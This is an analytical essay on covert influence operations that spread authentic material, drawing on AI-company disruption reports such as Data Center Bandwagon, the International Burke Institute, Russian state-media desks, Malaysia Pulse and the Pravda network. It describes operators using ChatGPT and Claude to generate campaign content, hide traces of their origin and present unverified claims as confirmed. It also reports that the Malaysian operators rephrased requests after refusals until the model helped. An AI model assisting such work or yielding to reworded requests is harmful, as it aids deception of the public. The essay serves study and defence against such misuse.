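# Why content-based misuse policies miss influence operations built on authentic material

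## What makes an influence operation deceptive when its content is true

An influence operation is an organised effort to shape opinion or politics while hiding who runs it, who pays for it, or that its participants are working together. Governments, party operatives, exile movements and advertising agencies all run them. Many of these operations spread false stories, but others invent little and work with authentic material. Authentic material is content that is accurate, or that really comes from the author, outlet or document the operators took it from, however they then use it.

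OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) gives a small example. Accounts on X posted short English comments complaining that AI data centres were raising ordinary families' electricity costs. They linked to legitimate news stories about capacity auctions, in which a grid operator pays power plants to stand ready for peak demand. The writers posed as Americans. OpenAI found that they had used its chatbot, ChatGPT, to produce the comments, and judged that they were probably a social media team at a private Chinese technology company working for provincial governments. Many Americans already had the same worry about their bills, and the linked stories were real, so a reader who checked them would have been reassured.

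### Five things that can be true or false

A post like this is honest in some respects and dishonest in others. Five of them are worth keeping apart:

- The claim: is what the text asserts about the world accurate?
- The document: is the article, photograph or leaked file what it purports to be?
- The named author: did the person or outlet on the byline produce it?
- The speaker: is the account or organisation now putting it in front of readers who it says it is?
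- The declared sponsor: does the stated backer, or the stated lack of one, match the facts?

The data-centre comments mislead readers about who is speaking, but an operation can also mislead them earlier, about who wrote the material it promotes. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described accounts, very likely in Russia, that used ChatGPT to promote the International Burke Institute (IBI), a self-described "expert community" with a street address in Israel. OpenAI's investigators sampled 36 articles linked to experts on the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet. One, on migration governance, was the work of three authors and came from the Migration Policy Institute, a real research body. The IBI site credited it to an Australian professor of food science, with her photograph. The text was genuine and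 its claims were as sound as in the original, but the byline was false. The site's political content was in its own material: a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia, and polemical reports on France, Germany and the United States.

In another Russian case, even the writers were honest. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, describes the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. The operators appear to have controlled it through an invented woman named "Mia Clark", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). They recruited people in Latin America who did the research in good faith and, on the available evidence, did not know who employed them. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence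 ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that much of what the centre published was these employees' own original work. The same operators also made fake leaked documents, so the operation combined authentic and forged material.

| | Data-centre comment | Migration article on the IBI site | Social Research Center's studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Drawn from real reporting, with a slant | As sound as the original | Good-faith research, accuracy unknown |
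| Document | Real news story | Real article, copied | Real research |
| Named author | Real news outlet | False | Real staff did the work |
| Speaker | Invented American | Supposed Israeli expert body, promoted from Russia | Centre run through an invented person |
| Sponsor | Undisclosed | Undisclosed and still unclear | Undisclosed, even to staff |

A content-based policy is a rule, or a way of enforcing one, based on the text, image or request itself. Such a check can cover the first few rows of the table. A fact-checker can test the claim. A search for the original can settle whether the document is real, and sometimes exposes a false byline too, as it did with the food scientist. But the content alone doesn't establish who the speaker or sponsor is. Suppose an American mother worried about her bills had written the data-centre comment herself, word for word, and linked to the same story.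 A rule that looks only at the text would have to treat her post and the operators' post the same way, because the texts are identical. Better fact-checking wouldn't help, because the post contained no factual error. *Beyond Disinformation* (Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues, 2026) surveys detection methods, including new standards for attaching tamper-evident records of origin to images. These standards don't help either, because a genuine press photograph keeps its record whoever reposts it.

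Careless translation sometimes reveals where a text came from. An IBI article on German politics referred to the "Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* means traffic light in Russian and several other Slavic languages, and no German or English speaker would use it to describe the country's "traffic-light" government. But the operators had asked ChatGPT to remove such traces from the comments it wrote for them.

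Fact-checkers can't always check even the claim, and they can't falsify a question. The first trend listed in Hybrid CoE's (2021) review of 2020 disinformation campaigns is hard-to-verify content, such as stories users said they had heard from friends or questions about known conspiracy theories.

### How the standard definitions handle true content

None of the working definitions of an influence operation requires a falsehood. OpenAI's August report defines these operations as deceptive attempts to sway opinion or political outcomes "without revealing the true identity or intentions of the actors behind them". *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a 2026 research paper, requires only that the effort rely "in part or in whole on covert activity". Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) has a slightly looser definition, which requires an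 intent to deceive, distort or covertly influence and adds that the people involved "typically" conceal origin, sponsorship or coordination. That wording leaves room for borderline cases, such as four accounts that used Anthropic's Claude models to prepare copy for the Russian state outlets RT, Sputnik and RIA Novosti. Those outlets' ownership is no secret, but the staff hid their own identities and sent stories through supposedly independent channels.

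The field's best-known vocabulary is less help here. Claire Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan introduced it in 2017, in the Council of Europe's *Information Disorder*, to replace the term "fake news". They sort information by whether it is false and whether the person sharing it means harm. Misinformation is false information shared without meaning harm. Disinformation is false information shared by someone who knows it is false and wants to do harm. Malinformation is genuine information shared to cause harm, often by making private material public.

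The data-centre comments are a poor fit for the category of malinformation. The news stories were already public, and a sincere American campaigner might share the same link with the same hope of stopping a data centre. It would be odd to call that information disorder. The operators differ from the campaigner in who is speaking and for whom, and neither falsity nor harm captures that difference. A category defined by harm also includes much ordinary journalism, since a reporter who publishes a true leak about a minister may well expect it to harm the minister.

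Camille François, then at the network-analysis firm Graphika, proposed an "ABC" of viral deception in *Actors, Behaviors, Content* (2019). Manipulative actors knowingly run covert campaigns and disguise their identity and intent. Deceptive behaviour covers the techniques, from bots to paid engagement, that let a few people appear to be many. Harmful content is the part every user can see, which François thought was probably why regulators had concentrated on it. Brookings' later article *Adding a D to the ABC disinformation framework* proposed distribution as a fourth element.

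The claim and the document belong under François's category of content, and the speaker and sponsor belong under actors. The named author partly fits both. Behaviour covers something the list of five misses, because the list describes one post at a time. For example, no single comment can show whether forty commenters are forty different people, so the comments have to be examined together.

One of François's examples shows how the three can be separated in practice. In March 2019 Facebook removed 200 pages, groups and accounts in the Philippines for coordinated inauthentic behaviour, its term for accounts that work together while misleading others about who they are or what they are doing. The company said it based the removal on "their behavior, not the content they posted". Later analysis found that some of the content was also bad, including hate speech and doctored pictures of politicians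 in wheelchairs, but Facebook hadn't needed that finding to act.

Malkamäki and colleagues take the idea further by grading how likely different combinations of features are to count as strategic misrepresentation. The features are whether the content lacks what they call epistemic diligence, whether the actors are inauthentic, whether they coordinate, and whether all this is undisclosed. An influencer who covertly passes on a manipulated video, alone and under a real identity, "possibly" counts. Fake accounts that covertly coordinate "likely" count even when nothing is wrong with the content, while bots that openly spread sound public-health advice probably don't. The grades reflect the researchers' judgement, not measured frequencies. Their content test also covers more than truth, since accurate facts used selectively or misleadingly can fail it. Still, the ordering seems right, because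 covert coordination is stronger evidence of a campaign than a false statement is.

Both works also caution against treating anonymity itself as deception. Malkamäki and colleagues consider it legitimate for a dissident under a repressive government to post without a name. Anonymous posting becomes deceptive when the person pretends to be somebody else.

### The Breakout Scale

Researchers and companies mostly use the Breakout Scale to assess how far an operation spread, which they can't determine from the truth of its material or the falsity of its personas. Ben Nimmo proposed the scale in 2020 in Brookings' *The Breakout Scale*. It has six categories, and he designed it so that investigators could apply it immediately from what they can observe.

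- Category One: the activity stays within one community on one platform. OpenAI placed its "Tech and Tariffs" case here, a Chinese-origin campaign of comments and cartoons against US trade policy, most of whose posts drew little or no response. It was largely opinion, though linked accounts also spread an invented story about stolen ChatGPT data.
- Category Two: the activity reaches one community across several platforms, or several communities on one. Anthropic gave this rating to a French advertising agency's network of about 70 fake news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles, some of them newly written and some reworked from real journalists' stories.
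- Category Three: it spreads across several platforms and reaches several communities. OpenAI put the IBI campaign at the lower end, mainly because its Telegram channels had around 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.
- Category Four: it leaves social media and mainstream media amplify it. Anthropic's example is a Russian operation in the Central African Republic whose slanted scripts went out daily on a local radio station, Radio Lengo Songo.
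- Category Five: celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it. OpenAI used this rating for the first time in October 2026, for the operation behind the Social Research Center.
- Category Six: it triggers a policy response or some other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

The ratings are less uniform than the numbers suggest. Anthropic gave a Category Two to a Malaysian network that was active on several platforms without breaking out to real communities. It gave a Category Three to a Bangladeshi operation, one that dealt in wholly fabricated news, while finding no evidence that the videos had reached anyone beyond the accounts that posted them. On Nimmo's definitions those two look much the same. The Central African rating is debatable too. The Wagner Group, the Russian mercenary organisation, had itself created and funded the radio station, so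 the broadcasts were partly the operation's own output and only partly a case of outside media taking the bait. (Other local outlets did carry the material.)

Reach is also the wrong measure for some operations. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* points to campaigns that build relationships inside a community and don't need a viral post. Nor does reach show that anyone was persuaded. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that only a change in behaviour, measured against what would have happened anyway, can establish influence, so a Breakout rating is best read as a measure of exposure.

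### Disruption reports as evidence

Most of these cases come from threat-disruption reports. In these reports, a company describes accounts it has removed, what their users were doing, who it thinks they were and how far the material spread, often listing websites and accounts so that other companies can act. Social media platforms published such reports before AI developers did. OpenAI began in February 2024 and had reported more than 40 networks by the following year, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Anthropic's September 2026 report has nine influence cases.

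These documents are the best evidence available on how operators use AI models, but the companies choose what to publish. Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. Nine cases chosen this way can show that a method exists, but not how common it is or what share of operations rely on authentic material.

Outsiders also can't see the full evidence, because the company keeps the prompts, log-in records and uploaded files, and readers get only excerpts and conclusions. François complained in 2019 of an "immense" asymmetry of information between platforms and everyone else, and AI companies now hold a further store of private records. Press coverage doesn't necessarily add independent evidence. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) relayed what OpenAI had said. The IBI case has a better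 outside check, because researchers whom the institute claimed as its own said the affiliation was false, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*. In the Central African case, an outside investigative group, All Eyes on Wagner, provided the initial tip and independently confirmed the identities of the people involved.

The companies also have limited visibility. Anthropic loses sight of an operation once its content is published and then relies on open-source research. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators rarely stay on one platform and sometimes use several AI models, so each developer may see only part of an operation.

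Finally, the reports include only operations that somebody caught, and careless operators are easier to catch. The people behind three Iranian operations in Anthropic's report hid their location with VPNs and foreign phone numbers but repeatedly named their institutions and roles in conversation with Claude. A disciplined team would not do that, and a team running a downloaded model on its own machines would leave nothing for an American company to find. OpenAI reports that China's strategy for influence operations favours running models this way.

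OpenAI's own interests are another reason to read its data-centre report with caution. The company needs data centres, the accounts in the "Tech and Tariffs" case probably belonged to a network that was attacking it by name, and the report presents American AI infrastructure as a democratic asset. This doesn't make the findings wrong, and OpenAI also reported that the campaigns had almost no success, which a company that only wanted to alarm people would not say. But a reader should separate the report's observations about accounts from its argument about geopolitics.

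### What the rules already forbid

On paper, the large AI companies and platforms already prohibit deceptive conduct, including covert campaigns that get their facts right. OpenAI removed the 40-odd networks for violating its usage policies, and Facebook had a policy against coordinated inauthentic behaviour by 2018.

The gap is narrower and has two parts. The first is that some rules apply only to false content. Pinterest's health policy, as François quoted it in 2019, prohibited promoting false cures, and a rule like that doesn't cover an accurate article published under the wrong professor's name. The larger part is enforcement that considers one text or one request at a time, even where the written rule concerns conduct. In the data-centre case, ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on a Chinese dissident, Li Ying, but produced the material about electricity prices for the same cluster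 of accounts. Viewed separately, the first request looked abusive, while the second looked like a citizen complaining about a bill.

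## How genuine material is turned into a campaign

An operator who finds a useful article can link to it, copy it, translate it, remove its label or repost it in bulk. Five operations that companies and researchers exposed between 2024 and 2026 illustrate these methods, which differ in what they falsify. None of the five used only neutral, genuine material, so in each case it matters which parts the operators borrowed and which they slanted or made up.

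### Selecting and amplifying: Data Center Bandwagon

The comments about electricity bills belonged to a campaign that OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon". The operators asked ChatGPT for comic strips about a grid operator's capacity auction, based on reporting in a legitimate regional newspaper, and for short comments on the same theme. They told it to argue that capacity prices were rising because peak demand was rising, that the new demand came from data centres and AI applications, and that ordinary households ended up paying. They also had it add text to generic pictures of the electricity market to suggest that the public was subsidising AI. The posts carried hashtags such as #capacityauction and #datacentersuccess, even though the campaign was hostile to data centres.

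OpenAI calls the American argument over data centres a legitimate debate. It called the story about stolen ChatGPT data entirely false, but didn't say that of the electricity posts. The operators chose the stories, pressed one conclusion and attributed it to invented Americans. Of the five elements, only the speaker was false, though the sponsor stayed hidden.

The people running the same accounts also tried to get a real person to criticize the United States. Posing as Chinese immigrants there (workers, students, mothers, clerks, investors), they asked ChatGPT for messages urging a YouTuber, a former Chinese police officer living in America, to speak about the failures of US policy. If this had worked, the officer's criticisms might have been sincere and made under a real name, and only the public demand for them would have been fake. OpenAI thought the tactic was new.

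The operators set out longer-term plans in work reports that ChatGPT helped them write and polish. In a report about Facebook, they recommended building trustworthy everyday personas, starting accounts with lifestyle, current-affairs and professional content, and having the accounts interact so that the engagement looked spontaneous. Much of what an account published would then be harmless, and those posts would make the political ones more credible.

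Russian operators have used the same method with better-known news outlets. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a network run by a Russian public relations firm and ANO Dialog, an organisation linked to the Russian state. In the United States, the network planted flattering coverage of Kirill Dmitriev, a representative of the Russian president, on news sites that publish articles for payment. It also promoted authentic Reuters and Politico articles about him while running surveys to measure whether Americans viewed him favourably. A second ANO Dialog network, aimed at Armenia's June 2026 election, repeatedly boosted real news articles that suited its purposes and sent readers to them to make its own assets look credible.

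In those cases the genuine article helped persuade readers, but genuine material can also serve purely as cover. Meta removed another Russian network, aimed at Hungary, whose operators had created some Facebook pages months in advance and posted legitimate news on them. Shortly before the campaign, they renamed the pages all at once and used them to push fabricated, AI-generated stories from fake news sites. A fact-check of those pages before they were renamed would have found accurate news.

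### Copying under a false name: the International Burke Institute

The operators behind the International Burke Institute (IBI) copied whole articles. The institute's website, registered in February 2025, filled up with academic writing over the following year. Of 36 pieces dated between September 2025 and May 2026, OpenAI counted 34 as copied. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported all 34 as misattributed, but OpenAI says this of only some of them, and others were years old.

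The false bylines range from plausible to absurd. Yunas Samad, an emeritus professor at Bradford University, wrote an article on the China-Pakistan Economic Corridor that Cambridge University Press published in July 2025. The IBI site credited it to a Nottingham professor who specialises in South Asian politics, and few readers would have questioned that. More strangely, the site credited the migration article to Kate Howell, a food scientist, and presented her as an expert at the Migration Policy Institute. One of the article's three real authors is Kate Hooper, who does work there, so this may have started as a mistake, with somebody looking for a photograph of Hooper and finding one of Howell. Quiroz-Gutierrez noticed that the site changed the byline to Hooper after OpenAI published its findings.

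OpenAI thinks the copying was meant to make the site look legitimate while obscuring where its content came from. The mix-up doesn't undermine that interpretation, since Hooper had not written for the institute either, but a wrong name on a page can be careless rather than deliberate.

Other entries on the site named the correct author but invented the author's link to the institute. The IBI listed Susan Ariel Aaronson, a professor at George Washington University, among its experts and offered a download of an article she had written for a Canadian research centre. The article's content and authorship were genuine, but she told Quiroz-Gutierrez that she had no association with the institute. The site invented such links widely. Šlerka (2026), in *International Burke Institute*, found that Radim Polčák, vice rector of Masaryk University in Brno, knew nothing of his supposed role until reporters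 contacted him. According to Brandt, in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, the site listed at least three current or former experts of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, none of whom had heard of the institute. UNICEF denied being a partner. Two of the listed experts, Shlomo Avineri and Jiang Ping, had died before the institute existed.

All these names lent weight to what the institute did produce itself, the Burke Sovereignty Index. The index claims to measure the "true sovereignty" of nearly 200 countries in seven areas, including "cognitive sovereignty". Šlerka reports that it ranks the United States first, China second, Switzerland third and Russia fourth. Ranking the United States first makes the index look less like Russian propaganda, which may be part of its usefulness. A report on the IBI site could then start from that ranking and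 argue that President Trump had given away some of America's autonomy on a visit to Beijing. Meta found that the operation used the index to argue that certain countries were losing their sovereignty to the United States, NATO and the European Union.

The operators surrounded the copied articles with a good deal of fabricated material. Meta describes invented analysts and investigative journalists on Instagram, with AI-generated photographs and videos in which they spoke to the camera. The operators also uploaded fake research papers by fictitious authors to real academic hosting platforms. Šlerka found the institute's content on websites that imitated magazines such as Forbes and Rolling Stone.

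The operators used ChatGPT for a small part of the campaign. It generated posts promoting the institute's articles, replies to Substack writers that usually ended by asking them to follow the IBI channel, and logos for a dozen Telegram channels. One operator also used it to write German posts for a Telegram channel called "Lahme Ente" (lame duck), which routinely criticised Ukraine, the EU and the German government. The articles and reports on the website did not come from OpenAI's models, so no filter on ChatGPT's output could have caught the copied scholarship.

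The campaign reached few people directly. The 24 accounts and pages that Meta removed had about 200 followers on Facebook and about 200 on Instagram, although the operators had spent around $6,400 on advertising. The Telegram channels did better, as the Category Three rating reflects. Follower counts may not capture the more interesting effect, though. Šlerka reports that the index and several of the institute's studies appeared in reputable media and academic texts, whose readers would have had no reason to look up a Telegram channel.

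The institute denies everything. In a statement carried by The Jerusalem Post, it said that it publishes original research and keeps an open-access library of works by scholars of sovereignty, "with full source attribution". Aaronson's article could reasonably appear in an open library, but Samad's appeared under a Nottingham professor's name, so the claim of full attribution is untrue. The institute also argued, in a passage that Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes, that third parties citing its work doesn't prove cooperation, funding or a shared purpose. That logic is sound, because anyone can promote anyone's website. Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, observed that nobody had signed the statement, that the institute names no founder or leader, and that it had not answered UNICEF's denial.

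OpenAI found online traces suggesting that a handful of real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions, but it could not determine how those people, the institute and the operators in Russia were connected. The people might be knowing participants, hired help like the researchers in the Social Research Center case, or something else. Meta goes further and describes the think tank as the operation's own creation, but Meta began its investigation with information from OpenAI, so the two companies' findings are not fully independent.

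### Translating and reframing: the Russian state-media desks

GTG-24015 is Anthropic's label for four accounts that prepared copy for Russian state media. One user, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, gave Claude Romanian and Moldovan news, polling data and social media posts from the Moldovan opposition. Claude turned them into Russian-language articles, which appeared on Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel and on RIA Novosti. Other Russian and Moldovan outlets then repeated the stories.

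News outlets often translate local stories from other countries, and translation alone need not make anything false. A Moldovan poll reported in Russian is still a real poll. RIA Novosti is openly a Russian state agency, so a reader who sees the story there knows roughly who is speaking. The deception came from repetition. Anthropic describes "false verification loops", in which a story passes through several outlets until each seems to have confirmed it separately. Each outlet may be real, but readers misjudge how many independent sources support the story.

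Reframing can also make a claim untrue. In one case tied to a Russian state-media operation, Anthropic found that an operator had produced claims that Claude flagged as unverified, then told the model to drop the caveats and present everything as confirmed. For example, a draft might say "a local channel reported, without evidence, that the minister had left the country", which can be accurate even if the minister never left. If an operator cuts this to "the minister has left the country", a true report of a rumour becomes a claim that may well be false, even though the operator has added nothing.

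Some of the desk's material was invented. The former Sputnik editor used the same tool to process real polls and to amplify fabricated, defamatory claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, ahead of the parliamentary election of 28 September 2025.

The other accounts covered by GTG-24015 did different work. A contractor used Claude to turn posts from Telegram channels into Latin American Spanish for Sputnik en Español. The contractor also supplied a supposedly independent Telegram channel, which plainly misrepresented who was speaking by making Kremlin-aligned arguments look like local commentary. An employee of a Russian state-owned outlet used Claude to write tickers, screen captions and voiceover scripts from Russian newswires and from statements by the foreign intelligence service and the Defence Ministry. At least one of these texts went on air. The employee's work is the most borderline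 of the four accounts because a state broadcaster that reads out its own government's line isn't obviously covert.

These desks had an advantage over fake American personas on X because their outlets already had audiences. The published pieces Anthropic could match to Claude's output ranged from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to the broadcast copy. Anthropic could not tell what share of the outlets' total production had passed through Claude.

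### Stripping the source: Malaysia Pulse

Malaysia Pulse looked like a local news site. Anthropic traced it to a commercial platform for manipulating elections, GTG-84005, which had clear links to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul. The company sold access to the platform, which was disguised as a defensive tool against disinformation.

Malaysia Pulse used genuine material from two kinds of news outlet. The operators' software scraped reports from legitimate Malaysian outlets, used Claude to rewrite each one several times and published the result under invented bylines. The site also republished articles from Russian and Chinese state-aligned outlets, including Xinhua, CGTN, Sputnik/RIA and TV BRICS. It omitted the state attribution and presented these articles as independent reporting by Malaysian journalists.

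The two streams ended up equally misleading, but for different reasons. The local stories were given a false author. The repeated rewriting, whatever its purpose, would also make the copying harder to find. OpenAI's investigators could locate the originals of the IBI articles, but a search for matching sentences finds much less once a model has paraphrased the text several times.

The foreign stories no longer carried the label identifying their source. A reader who sees "Xinhua" at the top of a report on Chinese investment can allow for the Chinese government's interest in the subject. Without that label, every fact in the article may still be correct, but the reader can't see the main reason for caution. The unlabelled article is falsely attributed to a Malaysian newsroom, and no such independent newsroom existed.

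It isn't clear why a Turkish company working on Malaysian elections would want Russian and Chinese wire copy. The articles may have been there to serve a government's foreign policy, or they may equally have been free filler to make the site look active, since the operators had registered its domain only in May 2026.

The news site was one part of a larger business. The operators also produced dossiers of allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society organisations, which Anthropic says they entirely made up. They ran about a thousand fake X accounts and could set how many artificial views a target should receive; one request was for a million. Their platform also took in genuine census figures, election data and millions of voter records, and used them to target arguments about race, religion and royalty in each of Malaysia's 222 parliamentary constituencies. The operators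 did not publish this data, so no check on published content could detect it.

The operators' own dashboard software reported millions of views and likes for one senior official's account, but a company that sells influence has reasons to report large numbers.

### Relaying at scale: the Pravda network

The largest of the five operations is also the simplest. VIGINUM, the French government agency that monitors foreign digital interference, described it in *Portal Kombat* (2024). The agency found at least 193 websites that presented themselves as news portals but produced no original content. They copied from the social media accounts (mostly on Telegram) of Russian or pro-Russian figures, from Russian news agencies such as TASS and RIA Novosti, and from the official sites of local institutions. VIGINUM named the network Portal Kombat, but most researchers now call it the Pravda network, after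 the domain names of its newer sites.

The oldest sites date from 2013 and carried local news for Russian and Ukrainian towns, much of it about sport, festivals and official events. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, the network added 41 sites aimed at Russian-speaking readers in Ukraine. In June 2023 it launched five "pravda" sites for Western audiences, in French, German, Polish, Spanish and English. Between 23 June and 19 September, these five sites published 152,464 articles, or about 1,700 a day.

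Nobody could edit that much by hand, so errors remained. In a French article copied from TASS about Catherine Colonna, then France's foreign minister, the software translated her surname as "the Column". Some videos kept their Russian titles.

Because the network edits so little, its main decision is which material to copy for each audience. VIGINUM concluded that the network's "added value" lay in this selection. The French site, for instance, drew heavily on French-language Telegram channels, some with only a few hundred subscribers. During the crises in Niger and Gabon in summer 2023, it ran many pieces denouncing the French presence in the Sahel.

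Unlike Malaysia Pulse, which hid its sources, the French Pravda site printed them at the foot of each article, which is how VIGINUM could list them. Apart from translation errors, the document is usually what it purports to be. The deception is mainly about who is speaking. The site looks like a news portal for French readers but belongs to a network that DFRLab's *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025) linked to TigerWeb, an IT company in Crimea. VIGINUM also found that the content repeatedly presented inaccurate or misleading narratives, so much of this material is authentic only in the sense that it really comes from the sources named.

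A label at the foot of a page also tends to get lost when someone else cites the page. On 23 December 2023, a Wikipedia user cited two articles from the French Pravda site in a new French entry on a naval operation in the Red Sea. Both articles came from pro-Russian Telegram channels. A Wikipedia reader would see a footnote to what looked like a news site, and would have to open the article and scroll to the bottom to learn that it came from Telegram. Researchers use the term source laundering for passing material through other outlets or names until its real origin disappears.

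A later case shows how sites can spread a false story by quoting its source accurately. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a local Belgian station, Radio Prima, published a short article claiming that President Zelenskyy of Ukraine had told the Belgian prime minister by telephone that the situation at the front was "catastrophic". On 3 February, twenty Pravda sites and nine Telegram channels carried the story, mostly in French and English but also in nine other languages. Radio Prima normally covers entertainment. No other Belgian or Ukrainian outlet reported the call and neither government mentioned it, so DFRLab judged that it probably never happened. But Radio Prima had published the article, so anyone who checked only whether the Pravda sites had quoted it correctly would have found no error.

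The network has kept growing. Myth Detector's *Pravda Network* gives a total of 5,089,708 articles by 8 August 2025, and *Link by link*, by ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, gives more than 5.8 million since 2014. Estimates of the number of sites vary more. ISD counts 87, DFRLab counts more than 150 in over eighty languages, and VIGINUM counted 193, including older local portals, several of them inactive. Much of the network now consists of subdomains under one central address, so the total probably depends on what each researcher counts as a site. The European Union sanctioned TigerWeb and its founder in 2025, but the sites were still publishing and available to EU readers in April 2026.

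In November 2023 the five Western sites averaged about 31,000 visits each, or only roughly three per article if they were still publishing at their summer rate. Most of the network's influence, if it has any, would therefore have to come through people and systems that pass its articles on. ISD has found hundreds of web pages that cite the network, some on mainstream sites such as The Washington Post's. These citations aren't necessarily endorsements, since the citing sites also include NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news outlets.

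### Which requests would look ordinary on their own

These operations reach an AI company as a series of requests to a model, most of them mundane. The table sorts the main requests by how each would look to someone who knew nothing else about the user.

| Operation | Would look ordinary | Would stand out |
|---|---|---|
| Data Center Bandwagon | A comic strip about auction prices; text added to a stock image; a tidied list of usernames and links | Insults aimed at a named dissident; a work report on avoiding platform detection |
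| International Burke Institute | A LinkedIn post promoting an article; a channel logo; a summary of a Telegram channel | An instruction to hide signs that the writer is Russian |
| Russian state-media desks | A Russian article based on a Moldovan poll; a news ticker based on wire copy | An instruction to present unverified claims as confirmed |
| Malaysia Pulse and its platform | A rewritten news story; an analysis of census data by constituency | Removal of a state outlet's name; a dossier of invented allegations; software for artificial views |
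| Pravda network | A wire story translated into French (no chatbot use documented) | None documented |

The requests in the middle column involve working with genuine material. Those in the right-hand column are mostly for harassing a person, inventing an allegation or hiding who is behind the work. An operator who stopped harassing people and inventing allegations would no longer make many of the requests that stand out.

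Even the entries in the right-hand column are less clear-cut than they look. Millions of people who write in a second language ask chatbots to make them sound like native speakers, and the Burke operators could have made the same request by changing their wording slightly. Data Center Bandwagon's operators also asked for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms, which a spammer would want, but so might a marketing agency with twenty clients. An editor might remove an agency's name from an article because the house style puts credits elsewhere. The Malaysian operators seem to have understood how much wording matters. Anthropic reports that when Claude refused a request, they negotiated more innocent phrasing and kept building towards the same capability.

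Some of the most important steps involved no request to a language model. People can paste a link under a comment without one, and the Pravda sites were already copying and machine-translating Telegram posts in bulk in the summer of 2023. The Burke Institute's operators put published scholarship on a website, and it needed no rewriting to look scholarly.

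## How true material misleads, and how much effect it has

An operator who reposts only accurate stories can still mislead people, because readers draw conclusions from the stories as a group as well as from each one. A small numerical example shows how.

### Twenty stories out of a hundred

Suppose newspapers publish 100 stories about a city's public hospitals in one year. Twenty are bad news, such as a botched operation or a patient left in a corridor, and the other 80 are neutral or good. A channel called City Health Watch reposts the 20 bad ones word for word, with links to the originals.

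Ana assumes the channel shows a neutral sample of hospital news, and she had no earlier view of the hospitals. A standard way to estimate the chance that her next story will be bad is to add one to the number of bad stories she has seen, add two to the total she has seen, and divide the first number by the second. That gives 21/22, so Ana expects about a 95% chance that the next hospital story she comes across will be bad, though none of the 80 stories she hasn't seen is bad.

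Ben reads the same 20 posts, but he knows that a private hospital chain runs the channel and wants the public hospitals to look dangerous. He also knows roughly how many hospital stories the papers ran. He reasons that the chain would have posted any other bad story it found, so the other 80 are probably fine. His estimate is 20%, which is correct. A fact-checker checking the channel would confirm every post, which might make Ana even more confident in her mistaken conclusion.

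The unbroken run of bad news could still have made Ana suspect the channel, though. If every share of bad news from 0 to 100% was equally likely beforehand, a channel that sampled the news neutrally would show 20 bad stories out of 20 only once in 21 times, while a slanted channel would do so every time. The run therefore multiplies the odds of a slant by 21, which would raise an initial suspicion of 10% to 70%.

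So a reader who counts the stories can notice that a channel is completely one-sided. Operators can hide this by adding harmless posts, as the people behind Data Center Bandwagon planned to do with lifestyle content. They can also spread the 20 stories over 20 accounts, so that no single account has a one-sided record and Ana seems to be hearing from 20 separate patients. Repetition may also help operators. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes the "illusory truth effect", in which people rate a statement as truer after seeing it several times, and raises the possibility that operators could use AI to exploit it across many accounts.

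### Why the hidden interest matters

Economists have a formal account of Ben's reasoning. In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Paul Milgrom modelled a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but can't lie about them. The buyers assume that anything the salesman withholds is unfavourable.

Suppose, for example, that every used-car dealer has an inspection report grading a car from 1 to 5, that the grades are equally common, and that buyers pay according to the grade they expect. If no dealer showed a report, buyers would expect a 3, so dealers with a 4 or a 5 would do better by showing theirs. Buyers would then expect a 2 on average from the remaining dealers, so dealers with a 3 would show their reports too. That would lower the average to 1.5, so dealers with a 2 would do the same, and only the reports for cars graded 1 would stay hidden. Buyers would then know every car's grade,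 even though the dealers acted only out of self-interest.

That result depends on what the buyers know. Milgrom and John Roberts explained in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986) that a single interested source is enough if the audience reasons strategically and knows what the source wants. Ben meets both conditions. Ana can't meet the second because the channel conceals who runs it. An operator who hides the sponsor withholds the fact that a careful reader needs to correct for the selection. Milgrom and Roberts also showed that sources with sufficiently opposed interests can make up for a reader's ignorance. If the city's health department reposted the other 80 stories, Ana could arrive at 20% without knowing anything about either owner, but only if she read both channels and counted the stories.

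Disclosing who owns a channel doesn't fully solve the problem. Ronald Dye (1985) pointed out that silence is hard to interpret when the audience can't tell whether the source has anything to withhold. Similarly, a reader who knows who owns City Health Watch but not how many hospital stories exist can conclude only that there were at least 20 bad ones. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin (2021) ran the disclosure game in a laboratory and found that receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders had kept back, even though they knew the senders' incentives. An openly partisan channel can therefore still mislead hurried readers, but a covert one also leaves careful readers unable to adjust for its selection of stories.

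### Accurate headlines and vaccine intentions

We can't tell from theory how large the effect is. The best-known estimate comes from ordinary American news on Facebook, with no covert operator involved. In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) compared posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false with unflagged posts that cast doubt on COVID-19 vaccines. They treated a post's impact as a combination of how persuasive it was and how many people saw it.

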